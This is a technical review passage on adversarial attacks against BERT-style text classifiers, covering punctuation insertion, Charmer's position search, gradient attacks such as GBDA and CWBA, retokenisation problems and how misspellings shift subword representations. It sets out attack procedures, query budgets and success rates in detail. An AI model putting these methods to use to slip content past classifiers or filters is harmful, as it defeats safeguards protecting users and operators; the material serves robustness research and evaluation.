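On MR, another collection of short film reviews, the punctuation attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 83.8% to 17.4%. It used about 75 queries per text and changed 18% of the words. TextFooler lowered accuracy further, to 9.4%, but needed about 119 queries. Punctuation works better when the attacker can try only a few options per word, because a suitable synonym may not exist, while almost any word can take an apostrophe. A third attack, SememePSO, evolves a population of altered texts instead of editing one text greedily. It lowered accuracy to 7% but used almost 5,000 queries per text.

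Much of the drop in accuracy depends on where the attack inserts the mark. When the attack tried every position, apostrophes alone lowered BERT's accuracy to 19.6%. When it chose one position at random in each word, accuracy fell only to 39.0%. For hyphens, the figures were 33.4% and 47.2%. Every such insertion splits the word in two, so the particular pieces on either side of the mark evidently matter as well as the split itself, although trying more positions also gives the attack more chances to succeed.

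Formento and colleagues conclude that punctuation is a better choice than extra letters. The evidence that it affects the classifier more strongly is mixed. In a comparison with the letters "a" to "m" on the same film reviews, the apostrophe lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points more than a letter did. The hyphen's advantage was at most 3.2 points, and two of the letters did slightly more harm than the hyphen. Full stops and commas were the most damaging marks, but a defender can remove them from the middle of words more easily than hyphens and apostrophes, which ordinary English words often contain.

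The clearer advantage is that people can still read the text. Formento and colleagues adapted a standard test of reading speed, in which two people read lists of altered words aloud:

| Insertion | Words per minute | Words misread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 0% |
| Apostrophes | 63.4 | 1.4% |
| Mixed punctuation marks | 32.5 | 6.2% |
| Letters | 7.0 | 71.4% |

The differences are very large, but the test did not use the texts that the attack produces. It used a simpler method that inserts characters at random, without any queries, in up to nearly every gap between letters. At the highest rate, extra letters turn "financially" into "fdiunlavnyckiwaulvlwyv", which hardly anyone could read. The optimised attack puts a single mark into a word. Extra letters would probably slow readers much less if they were also limited to one per word, so the ninefold difference in speed is weak evidence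 about the texts in the main experiment. The exact figures are also uncertain because there were only two readers.

### Charmer's search for a position

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents Charmer, an attack that looks for important character positions instead of important words. A text of N characters has 2N + 1 positions, one for each character and one for each gap, including the gaps at either end, so "dull" has nine. Charmer can replace or delete a character, or insert one in a gap.

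Charmer measures the classifier's error with a margin:

loss = highest score among the wrong labels − score of the correct label

The loss is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong. Each round of the attack then has three steps:

1. Put a space at each position in turn, either in place of the character or in the gap. If the position already holds a space, delete it. Query the classifier each time and keep the 20 positions with the highest loss.
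2. At each of these positions, try every character in the alphabet, as well as deletion. The alphabet consists of all the characters that occur in the dataset.
3. Keep the single change with the highest loss. If the label has not changed, start again from step 1 with the altered text.

A space suits BERT well as the test character, although Abad Rocamora and colleagues do not present it as a way to probe the tokeniser. WordPiece never joins text across a space, so a space inside a word always breaks it. In effect, step 1 measures how much breaking the word at each possible point harms the classifier. Charmer repeats this measurement after each edit, so it can detect that "warm" has become more important now that "funny" is broken. The common loop would miss this because it ranks the words only once.

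Charmer searches thoroughly, which takes many queries. Sentences in SST-2, the film-review dataset, have about 214 positions on average. If the alphabet is assumed to have 60 characters, one round takes 214 queries for the positions and 20 × 61 = 1,220 for the characters, or 1,434 in total. Trying all characters at all positions would take about 13,000. A faster version keeps only the best position and needs 275 queries per round. Queries to a local copy of the model run in large batches, and the full attack took 1.3 seconds per SST-2 sentence. Needing 1,434 queries for a single edit would be a serious obstacle against an online service that charges for each query or limits their number.

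Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with earlier attacks on the same fine-tuned BERT models. Two of the earlier attacks edit characters in simpler ways. DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues, finds the important words and gives each a random typo without testing alternatives. An attack by Pruthi and colleagues repeatedly makes the most harmful single-character change it can find. The table gives each attack's success rate and average character edit distance on SST-2 and on AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic. The success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turned into errors.

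| Attack | SST-2 success | SST-2 distance | AG-News success | AG-News distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 3.7 | 60.5% | 11.8 |
| TextBugger | 68.5% | 6.0 | 50.9% | 19.8 |
| TextFooler | 95.2% | 17.2 | 79.0% | 53.2 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' attack | 90.9% | 2.2 | 90.0% | 6.3 |
| Charmer, fast version | 100% | 1.7 | 95.9% | 4.9 |
| Charmer | 100% | 1.5 | 98.5% | 3.7 |

Charmer changed BERT's prediction for every SST-2 sentence that the model had classified correctly, usually with one or two edits. News items took more edits, though still fewer than four on average, probably because they are longer and contain more words that indicate their topic.

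TextBugger did worse than DeepWordBug here, although it tests its candidates and DeepWordBug does not. Li and colleagues had found the opposite on the online services. TextBugger's similarity threshold may partly explain its lower success rate here. Its altered SST-2 sentences had an average similarity of 0.91 to the originals, compared with 0.80 for DeepWordBug's, so DeepWordBug may have succeeded with texts that TextBugger would have rejected. The success rates in the table therefore reflect each attack's filter as well as its choice of edits.

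The same caution applies to Charmer, whose only constraint in its standard form is a maximum edit distance of ten for SST-2 and twenty for AG-News. That constraint allows it to change "not good" to "now good", a one-letter edit after which the classifier would be right to change the label. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which could edit each word only once, could not change first or last letters or words of fewer than four letters, and could use only lower-case letters. Against an undefended BERT, this version still succeeded in 96.7% of cases, with an average edit distance of 1.9. Its rules would exclude the change from "not" to "now", so edits to very short words can't explain most of Charmer's success.

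### Attacks that consult the tokeniser

When TextBugger, the punctuation attack and Charmer target BERT, they judge an edit by the victim model's score. None of them runs the tokeniser to see what the edit does to the tokens. Researchers often describe character-level attacks as attacks on tokenisation. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025), for example, describes them as manipulating characters to disrupt it. That is a fair description of the effect on BERT, but not of how these three attacks choose their edits.

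An attacker who knows which tokeniser the victim uses could check a misspelling before querying the victim. BERT's vocabulary is public, so the attacker can run WordPiece on their own computer. For example, they could skip "robustnesss", which keeps both tokens of "robustness", and try "inspird", which breaks into three short pieces. Each is one edit away from the correct word, so an attack that looks only at the letters would have to query the victim to tell them apart. Checking the tokens would save queries only to the extent that larger token changes do more harm to the classifier.

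Ter-Hovhannisyan, Aleksanyan and Avetisyan (2023), in *Adversarial attacks on language models*, developed an attack of this type, which they call WordPiece filtration. It has three parts:

- For character-level edits, it adds natural typos to a word according to the word's WordPiece tokenisation.
- For word-level edits, it replaces words with synonyms from ChatGPT and then corrects their grammatical form. If "adore" replaces "like" in a sentence that contains "liked", for instance, the form has to become "adored".
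- It tries to keep the share of changed words low, taking into account how much damage each edit does to the model.

This description comes from the abstract, which gives neither the exact filter rule nor success rates for individual datasets. The rule might count the pieces, check whether the original token survives, or use some other property of the split. Trying to limit the number of edits makes sense for any greedy attack, since an early edit can turn out to be unnecessary after a later one changes the label. In the worked example, one more query would show whether "a wram and funny film" is enough to change the label by itself.

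Ter-Hovhannisyan and colleagues report that their best version ran 30–65% faster than Tampers, which they describe as the best earlier method, and changed a comparable share of the words. They also claim a state-of-the-art success rate. But the best version combines typos, synonyms and edit reduction, so the speed gain may not come from the tokeniser. Testing this would require running the same attack with and without the filter, using the same number of queries.

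Charmer ignores the tokeniser and already succeeds on every SST-2 sentence, so such a filter could not raise the success rate on that dataset. It could still reduce the number of queries an attack needs, which matters most against services that limit them. However, it would also make the attack more specific to one tokeniser. A misspelling chosen because WordPiece breaks it up badly may split differently under ModernBERT's BPE tokeniser, and an online service may not disclose which tokeniser it uses.

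Charmer, the attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, uses token boundaries when it targets large generative models, where each query takes a lot of computation. It first hides each token in turn to find the ones that matter most, then searches for positions to edit only within those tokens. It still uses the victim model's score to choose which character to change.

A more recent attack, also on large language models, leaves the text unchanged. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes a greedy search over ways to split the same string into tokens. The search starts from one segmentation and at each step considers slightly different ones, to find one that makes the model answer wrongly. The character edit distance is zero, so any harm comes from the split alone. However, the attacker must be able to give the model tokens directly. Someone who can only submit text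 to a BERT classifier can't do this, because WordPiece always returns the canonical tokenisation.

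## How do gradient-based attacks search among subwords?

A white-box attacker can use the victim model's gradients, but in BERT these reach only the subword vectors, not the letters that a misspelling changes. The tokeniser picks those vectors by looking up strings, a step that has no gradient. Older classifiers that take single characters as input don't have this problem, because each letter has its own vector.

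A misspelling can also change the number of tokens. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "boston", which is one token, and "bosfon", which becomes `bo`, `##sf` and `##on`. The gradient at the vector for `boston` can estimate the effect of replacing that vector with one other vector, but not with three, which would also shift the position of every later token.

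Two attacks get round these obstacles. GBDA keeps the number of tokens fixed and searches for replacement tokens. CWBA, the attack by Liu and colleagues, splits a word into pieces and replaces a piece in the middle, so that the result looks like a typing error.

### GBDA and mixtures of tokens

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles et al., 2021) introduced the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA). Gradient descent changes numbers in small steps, but an attacker can't turn `film` into `movie` gradually. GBDA therefore gives every vocabulary entry a probability at each position in the text and uses gradient descent to adjust those probabilities.

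Each probability comes from a score. At the start, the original token has a score of 12 or 15 and all other entries have a score of 0. With BERT's 30,522 entries, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 0.84, and a score of 15 gives it about 0.99. The search then runs as follows:

1. At each position, add random noise to the scores and turn them into weights with a softmax. This technique, called Gumbel-softmax, imitates a random choice of token but still lets gradients through.
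2. Mix the token vectors according to the weights. If `film` has weight 0.9 and `movie` 0.1, the model receives 0.9 × e(film) + 0.1 × e(movie), where e stands for a token's vector.
3. Compute a loss and adjust the scores to reduce it. Repeat steps 1 to 3 a hundred times.
4. Draw real tokens from the final probabilities, join them into a text and query the classifier. Stop when it gives a wrong label, or after 100 draws.

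No typed text could produce the mixture in step 2, which serves only to guide the search. The loss in step 3 has three terms:

loss = margin + λ₁ × fluency penalty + λ₂ × (1 − similarity)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much fluency and similarity count. The terms work like this:

- **Misclassification.** The margin is max(score of the correct label − highest other score + κ, 0), using the classifier's scores before the softmax. If κ is 5, the margin reaches zero only when a wrong label leads by five points. With two labels, that means a probability of about 99.3% for the wrong one.
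- **Fluency.** A language model with the same tokeniser as the victim predicts each token from those before it. The penalty is −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), so a token with probability 0.1 adds 2.3 and one with probability 0.001 adds 6.9.
- **Similarity.** The measure is BERTScore, Σ wᵢ maxⱼ (vᵢ · v′ⱼ). It matches the contextual vector vᵢ of each original token with the closest vector v′ⱼ in the changed text, and the weights wᵢ give rare tokens more influence.

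In a news item about Turkey's "accession talks" with the European Union, the search without the fluency term produced "accessrage negotiations". With the term, the subwords formed real words, but the text now described talks with Barcelona instead of the European Union. GBDA is therefore mainly a word-replacement attack, and its similarity term does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same. It also can't insert or delete tokens.

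On AG-News, GBDA lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. Guo and colleagues put the running time at about 20 seconds per text.

A mixture that fools the model may stop working when real tokens replace it. Gaiński and Bałazy (2023) measured this in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, using 1,000 AG-News training texts that BERT classified with 99.6% accuracy before any attack. Optimising plain mixtures and converting all positions to tokens at once reduced accuracy to 43.7%. GBDA's noisy mixtures, which are closer to real tokens, reduced it to 12.9%. Their own attack, MANGO, converts one position at a time and readjusts the others after each conversion. It reduced accuracy to 2.7%, but GBDA did better than MANGO on Yelp reviews.

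### CWBA and the middle of a word

CWBA uses the same kind of mixture, but only inside a few selected words. It has three stages.

To choose which words to change, CWBA computes the gradient of the margin loss for each token and ranks the words by the size of the gradient, averaging across tokens when a word has several. For sentence classification, the attack changes between two and fifteen words, adding more if the search fails.

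CWBA splits each selected word into at least three pieces, even if WordPiece would normally keep it whole. It takes the longest vocabulary entry in the first half of the word and the longest in the second half, then runs the ordinary tokeniser on what remains in the middle. In one example, "dallas" becomes `da`, `##ll` and `##as`.

**Searching the middle.** The first and last pieces stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts a mixture over the vocabulary for the middle piece. In the example, `##ll` can become `##11`, which gives "da11as". The loss is

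loss = margin + 0.1 × visual difference + 2 × length difference

Liu and colleagues measured visual difference by rendering every token in Helvetica and using an image-recognition network to turn each image into a vector. The visual penalty is the distance between the vectors of the old and new tokens, and the length penalty compares how many letters the two tokens have. CWBA computes the margin twice, once for the mixture and once for its most probable token alone, to reduce the gap between mixtures and real tokens.

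Just before the search begins, the classifier receives correctly spelled words split into unusual subwords, so its score at that point would show how much harm the split does by itself.

On AG-News, CWBA lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%, with an average edit distance of 17.3. When Liu and colleagues selected words at random instead, accuracy fell only to 54.2%, so most of the drop depended on which words were selected. Removing both the visual and length penalties lowered accuracy from 3.2% to 2.4% but more than doubled the average edit distance, to 37.8.

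People also found the altered AG-News texts somewhat harder to classify. Human judges labelled 80.8% of them correctly, compared with 90.3% of the originals. Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves the label, which holds for most of the texts but evidently not all. In one Yelp review, the attack changed "stating" to "staging", a real word with a different meaning.

### Do gradients make the attack better?

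Liu and colleagues report about six queries per AG-News text for CWBA and 319 for the black-box attack DeepWordBug. But CWBA's search takes up to 300 gradient steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the model, and the query count evidently excludes these. Abad Rocamora and colleagues timed the attacks while comparing them with Charmer, their own black-box attack. The table shows their AG-News results for BERT. For comparison, the first column gives success rates calculated from the accuracies in the original GBDA and CWBA papers.

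| Attack | Success, original paper | Success, re-test | Edit distance | Similarity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 97% | 42.1% | 17.8 | 0.93 | 13.9 |
| CWBA | 97% | 86.7% | 15.7 | 0.65 | 174.2 |
| Charmer | – | 98.5% | 3.7 | 0.95 | 8.7 |

GBDA's low success rate in the re-test may be due to its settings. The similarity penalty was probably stronger than in the test by Guo and colleagues, because the texts GBDA produced had a similarity of 0.93 to the originals, compared with 0.82 in that test. CWBA did worse on SST-2, where it succeeded in 72.9% of cases.

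Charmer uses no gradients, yet it succeeded more often than CWBA, with about a quarter of the edits and in a twentieth of the time. This may be partly because CWBA can only use middle pieces that exist in the vocabulary, so it can't produce many of the simple misspellings that Charmer can try. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried a gradient-based version of their attack, Charmer, and it performed worse.

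### When the tokeniser cuts the text differently

GBDA and CWBA both search for tokens, but the attacker has to submit text, which the victim's tokeniser may split into different tokens from those the search found. Guo and colleagues give the example of `jui` and `cy`, which join to form "juicy", but the tokeniser then splits that word into `juic` and `y`.

Liu and colleagues describe a similar case in which `bo`, `##sl` and `##on` form "boslon", but the tokeniser splits that string into `bos` and `##lon`. WordPiece selects `bos` over `bo` because it is the longer match. A sequence of pieces stays the same when its text is tokenised again only if each piece is the longest vocabulary entry that matches at its position. The sequence is then the canonical tokenisation of that text.

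CWBA keeps the first and last pieces long because a short piece can easily merge with a neighbouring letter to form another vocabulary entry. Long pieces rarely can, since BERT's vocabulary contains only 1,573 of the 456,976 possible four-letter continuation pieces (about 0.3%), compared with 438 of the 676 possible two-letter ones.

The precaution only partly works. Liu and colleagues found that 31.2% of words were split into different subwords when retokenised, but this caused only 3% attack failures. They attribute 35% of all failures to retokenisation and the other 65% to searches that did not find a good solution. They do not specify what the 3% is a share of. If it means 3% of all attacks, the total failure rate would be 3 ÷ 0.35, or about 8.6%, which is within the range of roughly 3% to 14% across their datasets.

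Guo and colleagues found that the problem was rare in GBDA, with a "token error rate" of about 2%, and that the affected texts still fooled the classifier. They suggest drawing new samples until the conversion leaves the tokens unchanged, but their published accuracies already reflect the problem because they retokenised every text before scoring it.

The two rates are not directly comparable, since one counts words and the other tokens. If GBDA's rate covers all the tokens in a text, the unchanged ones will keep it low. In a text of 50 tokens, 2% is a single token, but that token would be a fifth of the changes if the attack had changed only five. GBDA's fluency term also favours ordinary words, which are more likely than CWBA's misspellings to produce the same tokens when the text is tokenised again.

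The same problem affects attacks on generative models. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing such models, retokenises the whole conversation to check that text input can produce the tokens an attack has found.

### Do the exact tokens matter?

CWBA's figures suggest that an attack seldom depends on one exact set of subwords. If the 31.2% refers to the altered words, and each word is affected independently, a text with four altered words has a 0.688⁴ (about 22%) chance of keeping all the subwords the search chose. Most such texts would then reach the classifier with at least one word split differently, and nearly all of them still worked.

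This fits the estimate from random typing errors that much of the harm comes from losing the original word. If the classifier relies on "boston", replacing it with `bos` and `##lon` may do as much damage as replacing it with `bo`, `##sl` and `##on`.

But the choice of pieces may still matter despite these figures. CWBA's search targets a seven-point lead for the wrong label, or a probability of about 99.9% when there are two labels. A text can lose much of that lead through retokenisation and still get the wrong label. If several words are altered, the others may also make up for one that has lost its effect. In the failures that Liu and colleagues trace to retokenisation, the intended pieces apparently fooled the classifier, but the pieces the tokeniser actually produced did not.

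A direct test would keep the same target words and replace their middle pieces at random, with the same edit distance. If the attack still worked nearly as well, most of the damage would come from losing the word. CWBA's test with random words doesn't test this, because it changes which words the classifier loses.

Guo and colleagues also ran the GBDA search on GPT-2, a generative model that uses BPE, and submitted the resulting texts to BERT, which uses WordPiece. For each item, the attack drew up to 1,000 texts and stopped when BERT misclassified one, which took 107 queries on average. BERT's accuracy on AG-News fell from 95.1% to 8.8%. The search never used BERT's tokens, so its success can't depend on a particular WordPiece split. However, GBDA mostly replaces whole words, so the result is weaker evidence about misspellings.

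### BERT-Attack and combinations of pieces

Word-replacement attacks also have to handle subwords when a word has no token of its own. *BERT-ATTACK* gives a pre-trained BERT the text with the target word visible, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as easily suggest "dog". It then takes the K most probable tokens at the word's position as candidate replacements.

If the word consists of t pieces, BERT gives K candidates for each piece, and the attack has to consider every combination:

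number of combinations = K × K × … × K = Kᵗ

With K = 50, a one-token word has 50 candidates, a two-piece word has 2,500, and a three-piece word has 125,000. Many of these combinations are not words. If the candidates for "communicates" include `speak` and `express` for the first piece and `##s` and `##ed` for the second, they combine into "speaks" and "expressed", but also into "speaked" and "expresss". BERT-Attack therefore scores all the combinations with BERT and keeps only the K most plausible.

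Retokenisation can also affect these candidates. If the vocabulary has an entry for "speaks", the victim receives one token instead of the two that BERT suggested. This is less of a problem than in a gradient search, because BERT-Attack tests each candidate by submitting the joined word to the victim. A different split may make a candidate less effective, but the attack counts it as a success only if the label changes.

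Including words with several pieces makes the attack somewhat stronger. On Yelp reviews, it lowered BERT's accuracy to 5.1%, compared with 7.1% when the attack skipped such words. It also took slightly longer on IMDb film reviews, where the average time rose from 14.2 to 16.0 seconds per text.

In other tests, BERT-Attack's running time varied widely. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured an average of 240 seconds per SST-2 sentence, with a standard deviation of 1,763 seconds, so a few sentences must have taken far longer than the rest. They do not explain the variation, but Kᵗ would produce this pattern, because when K is 50, a word with four pieces has 2,500 times as many combinations as a word with two. Gaiński and Bałazy modified BERT-Attack for their own comparison because it had trouble with subwords and took extremely long to run.

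## Does a larger token change move the model's representation further?

CWBA's results suggest that losing the original word matters more than which pieces replace it. A broader test has to compare how much the tokens changed with how far the model's vector for the word moved, over many words. One study of ordinary misspellings made this comparison and found that a word's vector moves further when fewer of its tokens survive. Another sorted words only by the number of tokens in their correct spelling, and found that the vectors of words with the fewest tokens moved most. Each result is partly due to how the study computed the vectors.

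### Measuring the token change

Subword divergence is the difference between the token sequences of the original and the altered text. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, describe it by sorting a word's tokens into three groups. (This is a different team from the one behind TextBugger.) If S contains the tokens of the correct word and S′ those of the misspelling, then

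- the retained tokens are O = S ∩ S′,
- the lost tokens are M = S − O, and
- the added tokens are A = S′ − O.

These are multisets, which can contain the same item more than once. The tokens of "hilarious" are `hil`, `ario` and `us`, and "hilariousss" adds `s` twice. An ordinary set would count the two added tokens as one.

Three measures turn the comparison into a number:

- Jaccard distance is (lost + added) ÷ (retained + lost + added). It is 0 when the tokens are the same and 1 when none survives.
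- Token-level edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. It works like character edit distance, with tokens in place of letters.
- The rise in token count is the number of added tokens minus the number of lost ones.

The table gives distances, calculated from the definitions above, for three published misspellings. "Contelders" comes from *Semantics or spelling?* (Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel, 2024). The other two come from Li and colleagues, who print the subword pieces without hash marks.

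| Misspelling | Original tokens | New tokens | Jaccard distance | Token edit distance | Rise in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contenders → contelders | `contender`, `##s` | `con`, `##tel`, `##ders` | 5/5 = 1 | 3 | 1 |
| effectiveness → efeectiveness | `effect`, `iveness` | `efe`, `ect`, `iveness` | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| insubstantial → insuubstantial | `ins`, `ub`, `stan`, `tial` | `ins`, `u`, `ub`, `stan`, `tial` | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

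Each misspelling has a character edit distance of one and raises the token count by one, yet the Jaccard distance ranges from 0.2 to 1. The token count can even stay the same when every token is replaced. Changing "and" to "abd" replaces one token with another, which gives a Jaccard distance of 1.

Jaccard distance can't rise above 1, so when a word is lost, the distance is the same whether two pieces replace it or ten. It also ignores token order and gives a two-letter ending as much weight as a long stem. Token edit distance increases with the number of pieces and accounts for order, but it also weights all tokens equally.

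All three measures depend on the tokeniser. Matthews and colleagues show that GPT-2 and XLNet keep "contenders" as a single token but split "contelders" into four. For those models, the token edit distance is 4 instead of 3, and the token count rises by 3 instead of 1.

### The CoLeS probe

Li and colleagues compared token changes with vector changes in a test they call the Contrastive Lexical Semantic (CoLeS) probe. They took adjectives from a sentiment lexicon, a list of words labelled positive or negative, and paired each adjective with two kinds of misspelling.

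The first kind was typing errors. For words of more than four letters, they either swapped two letters or replaced one with its neighbour on the keyboard, as in "carzy" and "craxy" for "crazy". They left the first and last letters alone so people could still recognise the word. The second kind was repeated letters, as in "baaaadddd". They collected these from 1.6 million tweets by searching for stretched versions of the words in the lexicon.

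The probe runs both versions of a word through a model and averages the vectors of the pieces if there are several. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two results, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. As a baseline, Li and colleagues also compared each correct word with the unrelated word "the". They tested the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier on the misspelled words, counting only words it had labelled correctly in their normal spelling.

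| What happens to the tokens | Example | BERT similarity | RoBERTa similarity | ALBERT similarity | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word's only token is lost | tasty → taaasty | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 56% |
| All of several tokens are lost | stun → stunn | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 65% |
| Some tokens survive | effectiveness → efeectiveness | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 80% |
| All tokens survive and others join them | hilarious → hilariousss | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 91% |
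| Comparison with "the" | – | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 | – |

Similarity rises with the share of tokens that are kept in all three models, even though they use different tokenisers. Li and colleagues left out changes in which a word loses tokens and gains none, because they found them almost impossible to produce. Even when they searched the tweets for shortened words, only about 0.5% of the matches were of this type.

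The size of the differences between rows is less certain, because the rows contain different mixes of errors. None of the typing errors left all the original tokens in place, so the fourth row contains only repeated letters. For repeated letters alone, BERT scores 0.62 when words keep some of their tokens and 0.69 when they keep all of them. The order reverses for ALBERT, which scores 0.77 and 0.74 respectively.

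In the table, "the" has on average as high a BERT cosine similarity to a correctly spelled adjective as the mildest kind of misspelling does, and a higher one than every other kind. Yet "hilariousss" is clearly closer in meaning to "hilarious" than "the" is. The classifier also labelled 91% of these mild misspellings correctly, so their sentiment mostly survived even though their cosine was no higher than an unrelated word's. A cosine of 0.69 therefore can't mean that a word has kept 69% of its meaning. At most, the scores can be used to rank groups of misspellings within the same model.

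### Extra pieces and their position

Some misspellings in the fourth row did badly even though they kept all the original tokens. To find out why, Li and colleagues looked at the ten best and ten worst cases of repeated letters, both among words that kept some of their tokens and among words that kept all of them. The best cases all had exactly one added token. The worst had at least two, with an average of 3.8 for words that kept some tokens and 8.7 for words that kept all of them.

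In one of the worst cases, someone had typed "warm" with dozens of extra letters. The tokeniser kept the token `warm` but added 20 pieces, such as `mm`, after it. The Jaccard distance is 20/21, or about 0.95, close to the value of 1 for a word that keeps none of its original tokens. Sorting words only by whether their original tokens remain would put this one in the mildest group.

For a more controlled test, Li and colleagues found 23 words with at least three stretched versions that each added the same piece a different number of times. For example, "amazinggggg" adds `gg` twice and "amazinggggggg" adds it three times. For 17 of the 23 words, ranking the versions by similarity gave the same order as ranking them by the number of added pieces. If the number made no difference, three versions would fall into the predicted order one time in six, or for about four of the 23 words.

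The number of pieces correlates with how far the vector moves here, but so does the number of letters. A version with more `gg` tokens also has a larger character edit distance, so the test can't show which of the two moves the vector. Li and colleagues found a similar trend among words whose only token was lost, where similarity fell as the number of replacement pieces rose. The Jaccard distance is 1 for all of these words, so it would predict no difference between them. Token edit distance fits the trend better because it increases with the number of replacement pieces, equalling k when k other tokens replace one.

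Neither measure accounts for where in the word an added piece goes. For BERT, similarity was 0.59 and accuracy was 74% when the new piece fell between existing ones, compared with 0.70 and 91% when it came at the end. RoBERTa and ALBERT showed the same pattern. However, insertions between pieces were so rare among the stretched words that their share for BERT rounds to zero, so the BERT figures for these insertions must rest on very few examples.

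Which piece of the word survives also matters. "Phenomenall" keeps `phenomena` and is among the best cases, while "enricch" keeps only `en` and is among the worst, although their Jaccard distances are similar (0.67 and 0.75). Li and colleagues conclude that the surviving part has to be a large portion of the word, such as its stem. Some of the best cases are doubtful, however. The lexicon lists "upseting" and "snobish" as the standard forms, so the probe treats the correct spellings "upsetting" and "snobbish" as the noisy versions.

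### One wrong letter in 68,725 words

The CoLeS probe contains only adjectives with a clear sentiment. Matthews and colleagues tested a much wider range of words, taking all 68,725 distinct alphabetic words of more than three letters from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They replaced one randomly chosen letter in each word with another random letter.

Matthews and colleagues ran the original and the edited word through eleven models from five families, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and the generative GPT-2 and BLOOM. They gave the models each word alone in one version of the test and inside a real 100-word passage in the other, so that the two passages differed by a single letter. They then averaged the final-layer vectors of each word's pieces and compared the averages.

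They measured similarity with cosine and with Spearman correlation, which ranks the values in each vector from smallest to largest and measures how well the two rankings agree.

The representations of words with the fewest tokens moved most. Without context, the Spearman correlation for single-token words was between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the model. With 100 words of context, it averaged about 0.5. For words with many tokens, it approached 1. Context raised the correlation noticeably for BERT and XLNet but made almost no difference for RoBERTa, BLOOM and the larger GPT-2 models.

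Most of the vocabulary is in the sensitive range. Up to 90% of the tested words had fewer than three tokens in their normal spelling, and more than a third of the English words had only one. After the edit, most had three or more.

Matthews and colleagues grouped the words by the number of tokens in the original spelling, not by a measure of divergence, although the two are related. When a letter changes, a single-token word loses its only token, while an eight-token word may lose only one of its eight. Their result therefore fits the CoLeS ranking and extends it to words with no particular sentiment.

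### How much the averaging contributes

Both studies represent a word by the average of its pieces, so part of the result follows from the method. If seven of a word's eight pieces stay the same, the average can't move very far, regardless of how the model processes the misspelling.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that every piece has a vector of length one and that the vectors of different pieces are at right angles. The cosine of the two averages then depends only on how many tokens there are and how many survive:

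cosine = retained tokens ÷ √(original tokens × new tokens)

If a misspelling replaces one of the original tokens with two new ones, the formula gives:

| Tokens in the original word | Jaccard distance | Cosine from averaging alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.82 |

These figures rise in the same way as those Matthews and colleagues measured, although the calculation uses no language model. Real vectors are not at right angles, and the encoder changes them at every layer, so the calculation can't show how much of the published trend comes from averaging. But it does mean that the trend is partly token overlap measured in another way.

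The accuracy figures from the CoLeS probe don't depend on this averaging, because a BERT classifier bases its label on the vector at the classification token. Accuracy still rose from 56% when a word's only token was lost to 91% when all tokens survived, so the number of surviving tokens seems to affect the model itself.

Another distortion comes from comparing words with different numbers of tokens. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, studied pairs of different, correctly spelled words, grouped by whether BERT's tokeniser split neither word, one of them, or both. They chose the pairs so that the words in each group were equally similar in meaning according to WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges words by their senses. The cosine similarity between BERT's representations was nevertheless clearly higher when both words were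 split.

In a second test, Garí Soler and colleagues used the cosine to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. They set the decision rule on words with a single token, then applied it to split words. It correctly classified only 18 of the 97 pairs in which the meaning differed. The cosines between split words were so high that the rule classified nearly all pairs as having the same meaning.

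This affects the first two rows of the CoLeS table. The first usually compares a whole word with a split one, and the second usually compares two split words. Part of BERT's rise in similarity from 0.29 to 0.41 may therefore reflect the number of split words, even though the original tokens are completely lost in both rows. RoBERTa's accuracy supports this explanation. Its similarity is also lower in the first row, but its classifier was more accurate there (66% compared with 60%).

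Splitting a word into more pieces is not harmful in itself. Garí Soler and colleagues tested pairs of split nouns, each with only one meaning, and found that BERT's similarity scores correlated more strongly with WordNet when the nouns had many pieces (0.49) than when they had few (0.37). These nouns were spelled correctly, such as "tomfoolery", which becomes `tom`, `##fo`, `##ole`, `##ry`. Such a sequence may have appeared in BERT's pre-training data, allowing BERT to learn its meaning, whereas a random misspelling usually produces a sequence that did not appear there.

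### Why cosine can mislead

A property called anisotropy helps explain the scores for "the". *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), a study of the geometry of these vectors, defines anisotropy as the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs of tokens. It would be close to zero if a model's vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In BERT-type models it is often high, so even unrelated words look similar. The paper traces this to a few "rogue" dimensions, positions in the vector whose values are so large that they dominate the cosine.

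The invented vectors u = (1, 2, 3, 4, 50) and v = (4, 3, 2, 1, 50) show the effect. Their first four values run in opposite orders, but both vectors end in 50. Their cosine is 2,520 ÷ 2,530, or 0.996. Their Spearman correlation is 0, because the 50 counts only as the highest rank.

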